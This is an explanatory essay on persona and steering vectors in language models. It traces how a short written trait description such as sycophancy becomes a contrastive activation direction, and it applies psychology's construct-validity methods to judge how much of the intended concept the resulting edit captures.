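# From a written trait to an activation edit: how much of the intended concept survives

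## How is a written trait turned into a direction inside a model?

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by editing the numbers the model computes as it processes text. It doesn't change the model's trained weights or require special wording in the user's prompt. A developer finds a pattern of internal numbers associated with a behaviour, then adds or subtracts it as the model generates each word. Researchers have used steering to switch the language a model answers in, make it refuse more or fewer requests, and alter character traits such as humour or a habit of flattery.

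In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a version that starts from a developer's short written description of a trait. An automated pipeline turns the description into a *steering vector*, a direction to add to the model's internal numbers. A steering vector built this way for a character trait is called a *persona vector*. The procedure is easy to repeat because nobody has to collect or label examples by hand. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of the default character of chat models, applied it to 240 traits. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes uses beyond steering, such as detecting a shift in character before a model begins its reply and screening training data for samples likely to cause such a shift.

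All of these uses assume that a vector labelled "sycophancy" represents what its author meant by the word. The label comes from the written description, but several steps separate that description from the generated texts used to compute the vector. How much of the intended concept the vector represents, and what else it represents, depends on those steps.

### Activations and the residual stream

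A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a long list of numbers for each one. These lists, or vectors, pass through a stack of *layers*. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, worked with four small open models of between 26 and 36 layers and describes the two parts that every layer contains. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector they received. Write $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for the vector of token $i$ after layer $\ell$. Leaving out a rescaling step, the next layer computes

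$$\tilde h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{attn}\big(h_{\le i}^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{mlp}\big(\tilde h_i^{(\ell)}\big).$$

This running sum is the *residual stream*, and its value for one token at one layer is an *activation*. Each layer adds to the stream instead of overwriting it, so anything a developer adds at layer 15 reaches every later layer and feeds into the choice of the next word.

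Steering also relies on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that models encode recognisable concepts, such as sentiment or truthfulness, as directions in activation space. Early support came from word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result that is close to the vector for "queen". If sycophancy has a direction $v$, moving an activation along $v$ should make the model more sycophantic.

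*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model must represent far more features than its residual stream has dimensions. The usual explanation for how it does this is *superposition*, in which features are represented as overlapping directions in the same space. If that is right, pushing an activation along one direction also moves it some way along the directions that overlap with it, so even a perfectly chosen vector would have side effects.

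### From the description to a set of examples

Sycophancy is a convenient example because nearly every study of persona vectors includes it. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, describe a sycophantic model as one that "defers excessively to user views, agrees regardless of evidence, and avoids honest pushback". A model low in the trait keeps to accurate positions and disagrees respectfully. The developer only has to supply a description of about this length.

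A capable language model expands the written trait into prompts and questions. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write five pairs of opposed system prompts, forty questions and a scoring rubric for each trait. A system prompt is a standing instruction that a chat model receives before the user's message. The choice of writer had a modest effect. The resulting vectors averaged 9.60 on a personality benchmark when Claude wrote the prompts and 8.93 when a Qwen2.5 model with about a billion parameters wrote them.

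For sycophancy, Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, used prompts that instruct the model to agree with users and tell them what they want to hear, sacrificing accuracy if necessary. The opposing prompts ask for candour. The questions must also give the model an opportunity to flatter. For example, one of Zeng and colleagues' questions invites the model to agree that social media has made society shallower. A sycophantic answer accepts the premise, while a candid one evaluates it. Feng and colleagues built each vector from half of their forty questions and kept the other half for testing.

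Next, the target model, which the developer wants to steer, answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. Twenty questions and five prompt pairs give 100 answers for each kind of prompt. *The Assistant Axis* used 2,400 for each kind, for every trait. The result is *contrastive data*, two sets of texts that should differ only in whether they show the trait.

Models do not always play the part, so the procedure includes a filter. An *LLM judge*, a language model that scores texts against the rubric, rates each answer from 0 to 100. Wu and Henriksson kept an answer only if it reached 50 both for showing the intended trait and for coherence. The filter can discard a great deal. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted vectors for "evil" from OLMo-3, an open model, at a stage when it had not yet learned to follow instructions.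 They set the trait up in three ways. Character descriptions gave usable pairs 72% of the time, stories 28% and dialogues 14%. Which judge did the filtering mattered much less. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash in place of GPT-4.1-mini, the vector for each of four traits kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.93 with the original. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.)

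### From the examples to a direction

The developer runs the surviving answers through the target model and records its activations. Each answer has many tokens, and the usual choice is to average over all of them at a given layer $\ell$, which leaves one vector $a_\ell^{(i)}$ per answer. Wu and Henriksson also computed an average over the prompt's tokens and a reading at the prompt's last token, but steered with the average over the response. With $S^+$ as the set of sycophantic answers and $S^-$ as the set of candid ones, the persona vector is the *mean difference*:

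$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|S^+|}\sum_{i\in S^+} a_\ell^{(i)} \;-\; \frac{1}{|S^-|}\sum_{j\in S^-} a_\ell^{(j)}.$$

Suppose each activation held only two numbers, and sycophantic answers averaged (5, 3) while candid ones averaged (5, 1). Subtracting the candid average from the sycophantic one gives (0, 2), which removes the shared 5 and leaves only what separates the two sets.

In real models, activations with and without a trait are mostly the same. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) gave a model 948 social situations under four system prompts, three for different kinds of sycophancy and one neutral. Activations for two different personas in the same situation had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, nearly the same as for one persona in two different situations. Sycophancy changed the activations only slightly, so isolating it requires subtracting the shared part.

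Subtraction fully cancels the content of the questions only when both sets answer the same questions. If the filter drops a sycophantic answer but keeps its candid partner, a little of that question's content stays in the vector. More generally, the vector keeps any average difference between the sets, including *confounds*, which are features other than the trait that happen to vary with it. Even a direction that cleanly separates the two sets may not affect what the model writes. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) gives this caution about its own sycophancy vectors.

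Related methods differ in how they get from contrasts to a vector. Activation addition subtracts the activations of a single pair of prompts and adds the result at one token position. Contrastive activation addition averages the differences over many pairs, usually read at one token position; *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) writes it as

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)\big),$$

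which equals the difference of the two means when no pair has lost a member. Methods based on principal components collect the same differences but take the direction along which they vary most, not their average.

Two other tools come up often. A *probe* is a direction used to detect a concept by projecting an activation onto it to get a number. A persona vector can also serve as a probe, though a direction that detects a trait well may not be good at producing it. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that approximates an activation $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *SLAM* (2026), which uses SAEs to find features of sentence structure, writes this as $h \approx W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\phi(h)$, where the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are the dictionary's directions and most entries of $\phi(h)$ are zero. Many of the learned directions are interpretable,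 but SAEs often do worse than simple linear methods.

### From the direction to behaviour

To steer, the developer adds the vector to the residual stream at one layer each time the model produces a token:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha\, v_\ell.$$

The strength $\alpha$ sets how far the edit moves the activation. A positive value should strengthen the trait and a negative one weaken it. When the vector is the raw mean difference, $\alpha = 1$ moves the activation by exactly the average gap between the two sets of answers, so the commonly used strengths of 2 and above move it at least twice that far. According to Lambert, increasing the strength takes a model from mild agreeableness to absurd flattery.

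Researchers choose the layer by testing several. Feng and colleagues tried five layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at $\alpha = 1$ and had a judge score ten traits from 0 to 100. The average score was 50.5 at layer 5, 56.9 at layer 15, 71.4 at layer 20 and 56.7 at layer 25. Nearly half of the rise between layers 15 and 20 came from one trait, "careless", which went from 15.6 to 84.4. The scores for "calm" and "dependable" barely moved at any layer because the unsteered model already scored above 90 on both.

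Traits respond just as unevenly to steering strength. "Nervous" rose from 13.0 without steering to 45.6 at $\alpha = 1$ and 96.8 at $\alpha = 2$. "Self-interested" rose only from 7.7 without steering to 20.8 at $\alpha = 2$. Feng and colleagues attribute this smaller rise to safety training.

The choice of which tokens to edit also matters. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) measured how much more sycophantic Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was under a sycophantic instruction than under an opposed one, then tried to close that gap by steering. A direction taken from responses and applied while the model wrote its answer closed 21.0% of the gap. A direction taken from the end of the prompt and applied across the whole prompt closed 54.5%, and the two together closed 74.9%. The two edits also used different layers, so the choice of tokens alone may not explain the difference.

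No standard recipe has emerged, as the settings in five of these studies show.

| Study | Questions per vector | Layer | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 20, with 5 prompt pairs | 20 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −1 to 2 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 40 | most often 20 in Qwen3-8B and 15 in gpt-oss-20b | 0 to 2.5 |
| Wu and Henriksson | 20, with 5 prompt pairs | near the middle of each model | −2 and 2 |
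| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | 20, with 5 prompt pairs | 16 or 20 | a fraction of the typical activation length |
| Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu | 256 | 15 (prompt) and 20 (response) | twice the average gap |

The strengths in the last column are not on one scale. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared models whose activations differ widely in size, so they first shrank the vector to length 1 and then multiplied it by $\mu_\ell$, the average length of the steered model's activations at that layer:

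$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + c\,\mu_\ell\,\frac{v_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell\rVert}.$$

Here $c = 0.5$ would mean a push half as long as a typical activation. Strength values, such as 2, are therefore hard to compare across papers.

### The fidelity gap

The *fidelity gap* is the difference between the concept in the description and what the edit does to the model. It includes whatever the description covers that the edit fails to produce (what is *lost*) and any changes the edit makes that the description does not cover (what is *added*). These need separate measurements because an edit can have one problem without the other. For example, a sycophancy vector might make a model agree with political opinions but leave its feedback on bad business plans as frank as before, which is a loss. Another might produce the full range of flattery but also make the model write longer answers, which is an addition.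 Both problems can occur at each of the three translations: from description to examples, from examples to direction, and from direction to behaviour.

The example texts can lose the intended trait entirely. When Zeng and colleagues put the word "evil" in the system prompt of gpt-oss-20b, the model refused to write any evil answers, which left nothing to average. Usually the loss is partial. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted their sycophantic texts by type and found that emotional validation, one of three types they looked for, was rare, so few of the examples behind their vector contained it. Unintended traits can also enter at this stage. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' definition of sycophancy is about telling people what they want to hear instead of the truth, and it doesn't mention enthusiasm or warmth. But the character sketch they used to elicit sycophancy describes a man who offers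 "enthusiastic validation" and whose words are a "warm, empty echo", while his honest counterpart is truthful and careful.

The second translation reduces two sets of texts to a single direction, and one study has measured the loss directly. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu took 64 questions, each with a prewritten sycophantic answer and a prewritten normal one. They measured how far a sycophantic instruction, compared with an opposed one, shifted the model's preference towards the sycophantic answer. Then they reran the model under the sycophantic instruction and, at layer 20, replaced only the part of the activation lying along the sycophancy direction with its value from the opposed run. That removed 29.73% of the shift. Replacing everything except that part removed 48.51%, and replacing the whole activation removed 80.80%. (The percentages come from separate interventions and do not add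 up.) The direction therefore carries some of the instruction's effect, but most of the effect available at that layer remained after that part was replaced. The study covered one model and one trait, and it measured preference between fixed answers rather than free writing. The translation can also add unrelated content, because averaging can't separate the trait from a confound, and any consistent difference in tone or length goes into the vector along with the sycophancy.

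In the last translation, the model's other computations act on what the developer has added to the stream. The model's training may counteract the push, as with "self-interested", so that a trait present in the examples hardly appears in the output. The push may also affect behaviour unrelated to the trait. When Wu and Henriksson steered Qwen3-4B while it answered school test questions, its answers got worse even when they steered it towards "factual". A stronger push may recover some of the missing trait, but Moskvoretskii and colleagues warn that it can also make the text less coherent.

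## What would show that a direction matches its description?

Developers usually test a sycophancy vector by steering a model with it and asking an LLM judge whether the answers have become more sycophantic. A higher score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the vector and the judge can share the same mistake. In the procedure that Feng and colleagues followed, one language model wrote the contrasting prompts, the questions and the judge's rubric. If that model confused sycophancy with warmth, the vector would make answers warmer and the judge would score them as more sycophantic. Better evidence has to come from sources independent of those used to create the vector.

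We can't look up a model's true direction for sycophancy and compare an estimated direction with it. Psychologists had the same problem with personality tests, because they couldn't look up a person's true level of anxiety and compare it with a test score. In the 1950s they began to use the term *construct validity* for the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. We can also ask how well an intervention, such as a steering edit, captures the concept it is named after.

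### A network of expected relations

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) begins with a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation shows that the test predicts sweating, but not that it measures proneness to anxiety, because it might measure academic ambition instead.

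In Cronbach and Meehl's example, the scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.55 with how much painful shocks reduce mental efficiency. They have almost no relation to social class, career aims or values, although they should have one if ambition explained them. Together, these results fit anxiety and not ambition, though no single result is conclusive.

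The laws that connect a concept to other concepts and to observations form its *nomological network*. Researchers support the claim that a measure captures the concept by showing that it behaves as the network predicts. If a prediction fails, the problem may be the measure, whatever the researchers compared it with, or the theory. Even many successful predictions justify the interpretation only provisionally.

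For sycophancy, a small network of predictions can be useful. A model steered towards the trait should endorse an opinion more often when the user holds it than when the user merely mentions it. It should praise a weak poem more if the user wrote it, and give up a correct answer when the user objects. It should not become more likely to agree with claims the user rejects. This last prediction distinguishes sycophancy from a general tendency to say yes, which could produce much of the same behaviour on a typical test.

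Cronbach and Meehl wanted to estimate how much of a score reflects the concept, rather than simply judge a test valid or invalid. Suppose a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, and creativity is defined as independent of knowledge. The square of the correlation is the share of variation the two tests have in common, so at least 16% of the variation in creativity scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the scores also correlate 0.60 with success on a practical problem that calls for creativity, the relevant share is between roughly 36% (the square of 0.60) and 84% (what remains after subtracting the 16%). Similar arithmetic works for vectors. If a sycophancy vector has a cosine similarity of 0.5 to a direction for long answers, $0.5^2 = 25\%$ of its squared length lies along that direction.

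### Two ways to miss a concept

Forty years later, Messick named two main threats to construct validity in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*. *Construct underrepresentation* means that an assessment leaves out important parts of the concept. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that scores vary for reasons outside the concept. A science test written in difficult prose has the second problem, because weak readers score badly however much science they know. Messick held that both threats affect every assessment to some extent.

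Underrepresentation and irrelevant variance correspond closely to the two parts of the fidelity gap, what is lost and what is added. The match isn't exact, because an edit can also lose a trait that the vector fully represents if the model's training counteracts the edit's effect.

What counts as irrelevant depends on how the concept is defined, and Messick calls the question contentious. Skill in explaining mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of broader mathematical ability. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, two psychologists can disagree about whether the same evidence validates a test of aggressiveness because one means open assault and the other includes repressed hostility. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' definition of sycophancy leaves out warmth, so any warmth in their vector is an addition. A developer whose description mentioned gushing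 praise would count some of that warmth as part of the trait. Messick therefore treats validity as a property of a score's interpretation, not of the test. By the same reasoning, a vector can be judged valid or invalid only against a stated account of what it represents.

### Separating the trait from the way the data were made

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned these ideas into a procedure. They treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method, either of which can affect the scores. *Convergent* evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring one trait, and *discriminant* evidence is a lack of agreement between measures of different traits. To separate the effects of trait and method, a researcher has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the results.

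Suppose a developer builds vectors for sycophancy and warmth from the model's answers under contrasting instructions, and builds both again from short stories about contrasting characters. The cosine similarities below are invented and show three possible results of comparing these vectors.

| Pair of vectors | What they share | Trait dominates | Data dominate | Traits merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
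| Sycophancy from instructions, built twice | trait and data | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Sycophancy from instructions and from stories | trait | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Warmth from instructions and from stories | trait | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Sycophancy and warmth, both from instructions | data | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy and warmth, both from stories | data | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Sycophancy from instructions, warmth from stories | neither | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
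| Warmth from instructions, sycophancy from stories | neither | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The "trait dominates" column supports the name "sycophancy vector". The two sycophancy vectors have a similarity of 0.74 although they come from different data, and both are much less similar to the warmth vectors, even those built from the same data. Where the data dominate, the sycophancy and warmth vectors built from instructions are almost the same (0.82), while the two sycophancy vectors have little in common (0.30). A vector built from instructions may then mostly represent playing a part on instruction. Where the traits merge, the sycophancy vectors are similar to each other but just as similar to the warmth vectors, so the label "warmth" would fit them equally well.

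A simple model puts numbers on this. Let each vector have length 1 and consist of a part specific to its trait ($t$), a part specific to its data ($m$), a part common to all four vectors ($s$) and a remainder peculiar to itself ($e$):

$$v = a\,t + b\,m + c\,s + e.$$

If $t$, $m$ and $s$ have length 1 and all the parts are at right angles, the cosine between two vectors is $a^2 + c^2$ when they share only a trait, $b^2 + c^2$ when they share only a kind of data, and $c^2$ when they share neither. Where the trait dominates, averaging the rows and subtracting the cosine for vectors that share neither from the cosine for those that share only a trait gives $a^2 = 0.72 - 0.22 = 0.50$, so half of the vector's squared length is specific to the trait. Where the data dominate, the trait's share is 0.06 and the data's share is 0.58. Where the traits merge, the common part's share is 0.72.

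Campbell and Fiske set four requirements for such a table. Measures of one trait by different methods should agree substantially. They should agree more than measures that share neither trait nor method, and more than measures that share only a method. The traits should also relate to each other in the same pattern whatever the method. This last check is informative only with three or more traits. In the "data dominate" column, sycophancy narrowly passes the comparison with unrelated measures (0.30 against 0.24) but fails badly against vectors that share its data.

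The top row of the table is the same in all three columns because it measures reliability. Campbell and Fiske describe a continuum from reliability, which is agreement between very similar methods, to validity, which is agreement between very different ones. Much of the reassuring evidence about steering vectors is closer to reliability. For instance, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that vectors built from 100 contrasting pairs usually have a cosine above 0.9 with a vector built from 500 pairs. The 100 pairs came from the same 500, which guarantees some agreement. The close match that Moskvoretskii and colleagues found after changing the judge is also mainly evidence of reliability.

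The results in real tables are often worse than researchers hoped. Campbell and Fiske reprint results from a 1930s study that measured schoolchildren's courtesy and honesty with classmates' ratings and a word-association test. The classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy on the word test.

A vector extracted for a concept can also depend on the format of the examples used to extract it. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied seven concepts, such as "antonym", each presented as open questions in English, open questions in another language and multiple-choice questions. They built *function vectors*, which sum the outputs of the attention components that most affect a model's success at a task. In Llama 3.1 70B these vectors clustered by question format, with an average cosine of 0.90 within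 a format. Vectors for the same concept from open and multiple-choice questions were nearly at right angles. The format also changed how the vectors affected the model's output. When the model was given "salty" to continue, the antonym vector from open English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, while the one from multiple-choice questions mostly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 points.

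Vectors for occupational roles do better. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) base their tests on Cronbach and Meehl and on Campbell and Fiske. For each of six roles, they built one vector from questions in the role's own field and another from questions outside it. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the two vectors for the same role had an average cosine of 0.79, compared with 0.37 for vectors of different roles. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 0.77 and 0.55.

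This is good evidence, because shared questions can't explain it. One role's outside questions came from the other roles' fields, so the vectors compared across roles had some questions in common, whereas the two vectors for a single role had none. A harder comparison is available for a corporate lawyer and a professor of corporate law, whose complete vectors came from exactly the same questions. On Llama the angle between them was 37.1°, a cosine of about 0.80, which is slightly above the average agreement within a role. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the angle is between averages of 30 vectors, and Sampedro Mazon and colleagues chose that pair to be hard to separate. They also found that between 36% and 84% of each role vector's squared length lay along one direction common to all six roles. (The match with Cronbach and Meehl's range is a coincidence.)

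### Concept activation vectors and their critics

Interpretability researchers first asked whether a direction matches its label in work on image classifiers. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) let a user define a concept by supplying pictures of it, such as striped objects. They trained a linear classifier to separate the network's activations on those pictures from its activations on random ones. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary is the *concept activation vector*, or CAV. Persona vectors are built in a similar way, but from generated answers instead of pictures, and usually with a mean difference instead of a classifier.

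To find out whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", Kim and colleagues computed how the network's zebra output would change if the activation for a picture $x$ moved slightly along the concept vector $v_C$. With $f_\ell(x)$ as the activation at layer $\ell$, $h_k$ as the output for class $k$ and $X_k$ as the pictures of that class, the sensitivity and the resulting score are

$$S(x) = \nabla h_k\big(f_\ell(x)\big)\cdot v_C, \qquad \mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

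A score of 0.9 means a nudge towards "striped" would raise the zebra output for 90% of zebra pictures. A vector trained on meaningless pictures also yields a score, so Kim and colleagues retrained each vector, typically 500 times, against different random pictures. They kept a concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5.

This test screens out accidents of sampling, but a confounded vector can still pass. If every picture of stripes had been taken outdoors, a vector for "outdoors" could pass the test, because only the random pictures change across the 500 runs. Kim and colleagues also inspected their vectors by using them to sort pictures. When they sorted pictures of stripes with a vector for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest, which they offered as a sign that vectors match their concepts. They also noted that sorting can expose bias in the example pictures. The pinstripe result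 fits both readings, because suits are common in photographs of chief executives but aren't part of the definition of a chief executive.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, later showed that, under mild assumptions, a concept vector $\beta_N$ trained against $N$ random pictures approaches a limit $\beta_\infty$, and its variance around that limit falls as $1/N$. Using more random pictures therefore makes the vector more stable, but it doesn't bring $\beta_\infty$ closer to the intended concept, because the limit depends on the pictures the user chose to represent that concept. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier work by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which different example sets for the same concept gave vectors with low cosine similarity.

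Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, found that scores depended on the layer, a problem that more data would not fix. In a network trained on ordinary photographs, "striped" seemed to favour the class "tiger" in one late layer and to make no difference in earlier ones, although classifiers could detect stripes with over 96% accuracy in every layer. *GCAV* (2025) shows similar variation for "cobwebbed" in another network and proposes a single global vector to make the scores more consistent across layers. Consistent scores are easier to read, but they are not evidence that the global vector represents cobwebs.

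Vectors for related concepts could also overlap. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on artificial images in which only triangles could be red, then tested which concepts influenced its recognition of striped triangles. "Red" received a high score. Yet the network correctly recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test images, so it probably wasn't relying on colour. The vector for "red" had picked up some of "triangle", and the score reflected that overlap.

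A concept vector depends on the comparison set used to compute it. In a skin-cancer classifier, Nicolson and colleagues found that the vector for "regular vascular structures" was more similar to the vector for "irregular vascular structures" than to any other. They had computed both vectors using pictures without vascular structures as the comparison set, and the pattern disappeared when they used random pictures instead. The original comparison may have left the concept "vascular structures are present" in both vectors. Persona vectors can have the same problem, because contrasting sycophantic answers with blunt, neutral or kindly honest ones defines a different concept each time.

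A probe can detect a concept accurately by relying on whatever tends to accompany it, so high accuracy doesn't show that the probe's direction matches the concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a probe for each of 148 objects, then collected pictures that the probe wrongly took to contain the object. They trained a second probe on those mistakes, without any pictures of the object. The second probes detected the real objects with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two kinds of probe had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, partly because the second was trained on pictures that the first already responded to.

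Nicolson and colleagues recommend building vectors at several layers and checking that related concepts relate as expected. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose measuring whether a probe responds to the part of the picture that contains the object. Judging from psychology, researchers may be slow to adopt these methods. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, finds that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures remains unknown.

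### Six criteria

We can judge a vector by three criteria from psychology: convergence, discrimination and expected relations. We need three more for steering, because it uses the vector to change behaviour.

| Criterion | What it requires of a sycophancy vector |
|---|---|
| Convergence | Vectors built from different kinds of data agree in direction or in effect |
| Discrimination | It is distinct from vectors for warmth, politeness and other neighbouring traits |
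| Expected relations | Its effects relate to other traits and situations as the concept predicts |
| Causal effect | Adding it increases sycophancy more than adding a random vector of the same length |
| Uniqueness | No clearly different direction works equally well |
| Specificity | Adding it changes nothing that the description doesn't cover |

Success on one criterion doesn't guarantee success on another. Llama's role vectors converged across question types, yet steering with them raised the rate of successful in-role answers by only 7.0 percentage points at one sampling setting and by no detectable amount at two others. The equivalent gain on Qwen reached 22.8 points. A vector meant to make Llama answer in French also failed, so the weakness isn't confined to roles. Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors, by contrast, had strong effects but didn't converge across formats.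 Vectors they built from attention components chosen for responding alike in every format converged better, but their effects were smaller and almost vanished unless the prompt already contained examples of the concept.

A causal effect doesn't show that a direction is specific to one concept either. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) asked eight models to rate their own happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness, and built a probe for each state. Steering along a state's probe moved the matching rating in the expected direction in 25 of 32 cases. But only 9 of the 32 ratings were more closely associated with their own probe than with any of the other three. The ratings were mainly at fault, so validating a vector by asking the model about itself calls for caution.

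Testing whether a direction relates to other traits as expected requires predictions made in advance, which can come from a theory such as Schwartz's account of which human values go together and which conflict. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) instead used correlations among human respondents. It steered Llama 8B Instruct along directions for 16 questionnaire scales and recorded how the answers on every scale changed. The pattern of changes correlated 0.28 with the human pattern, a weak but statistically significant match. A separate run with nine directions built from contrasts reached only 0.14, which chance could explain. Even a stronger match would not rule out a mislabelled direction. Warmth and sycophancy probably relate to many other traits in similar ways, so a warmth vector mislabelled as sycophancy could satisfy most of the predictions for sycophancy.

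Uniqueness is a separate matter because different vectors may produce the same behaviour, as *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues from experiments on five traits. Specificity covers everything the model does, so it is broader than discrimination, which compares the vector only with the neighbours that a researcher thought to include. For example, a sycophancy vector can be far from the vectors for warmth and politeness and still make a model worse at arithmetic.

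## What is lost between the description and the examples?

A language model expands a trait description of one or two sentences into the few hundred example texts that a persona vector needs. The model has to fill in whatever the description leaves open, including which behaviours count, what to contrast them with, where they occur and how strongly they show. A developer who looks only at the finished vector can't see these choices.

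### One word, several readings

"Honest" can mean frank, and it can also mean accurate. Here are two short invented example sets for the same word.

| Reading | Question | "Honest" answer | Contrasting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt, not tactful | Is my poem any good? | No. The rhymes are forced and the ending is dull. | The opening works, but the rhymes feel forced and the ending needs more life. |
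| Blunt, not tactful | Is this jacket right for an interview? | No, it looks cheap. | A plainer jacket would suit an interview better. |
| Accurate, not fabricated | When did the Sydney Harbour Bridge open? | It opened in 1932. | It opened in 1957, after a fire delayed the work. |
| Accurate, not fabricated | What did you think of the file I attached? | No file came through. | I enjoyed it, especially the second chapter. |

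In the blunt set, both answers to each question give the same verdict and differ only in tone, while in the accurate set both are equally polite but only one is true. Averaging the blunt set would produce a direction for rudeness, which might not reduce fabrication. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* includes a pair of contrasting prompts for politeness, one asking for a diplomatic reply and the other for a blunt one. A vector from the blunt set, though labeled "honest", should therefore point roughly away from that study's politeness vector.

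Researchers don't agree on what honesty means either. According to *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025), some equate honesty in AI models with accuracy, while others stress admitting ignorance or behaving consistently towards users. An honest statement can be inaccurate, like the wrong call that a referee makes in good faith in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). Anthropic's guidelines for its model Claude, reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), describe honesty that is tactful but excludes even white lies, so the blunt set would be a mistake under that description.

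How a developer interprets "honest" affects what steering achieves. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), researchers steered Gemma-3 along a direction for truthfulness. Its answers became more accurate, but it gave way to users' objections about as often as before. Steering along a separate direction for sycophancy made it give way much less and hardly changed its accuracy. The truthfulness direction would therefore have done little for a developer who wanted "honest" to include standing by a correct answer.

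"Sycophantic" has a similar range. The dictionaries quoted in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) mostly describe insincere flattery of powerful people for personal gain. The scale's developers used these definitions and the research literature to draw up nine preliminary facets, including deference to authority, hedging and excitement. Zeng and colleagues' description covers deference and agreement but not praise, whereas the description in *Steering at the Source* (2026) emphasises both praise and agreement. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats praise and agreement as separate behaviours. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) cites evidence that experts consistently recognise unwarranted praise as sycophantic but disagree about many other candidates. A model generating examples may therefore write mostly praise if it sticks to clear cases.

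*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) measured how much the wording of the instructions affects probes trained to detect deception. The study varied the pair of honest and deceptive instructions, the layer, the set of facts and the tokens. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. These figures concern detection, not steering, but they suggest that developers who tune the layer and accept the first set of generated prompts are focusing on the less important choice.

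### What the trait is set against

Half of the contrastive data shows something other than the trait, and the description may not specify what. The negative prompt can ask for the trait's opposite or merely for its absence. Let $\mu_+$, $\mu_0$ and $\mu_-$ be the average activations on texts that show the trait, on neutral texts and on texts that show the opposite. Then

$$\mu_+ - \mu_- = (\mu_+ - \mu_0) + (\mu_0 - \mu_-).$$

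A vector built by contrasting a trait with its opposite includes the shift from the opposite to neutral as well as the shift from neutral to the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues define "evil" as actively seeking to harm, manipulate or cause suffering. Their negative prompt describes a man who is "a natural helper" and devotes every action to human wellbeing. Their vector therefore includes a push away from conspicuous kindness, which differs from a push towards harm.

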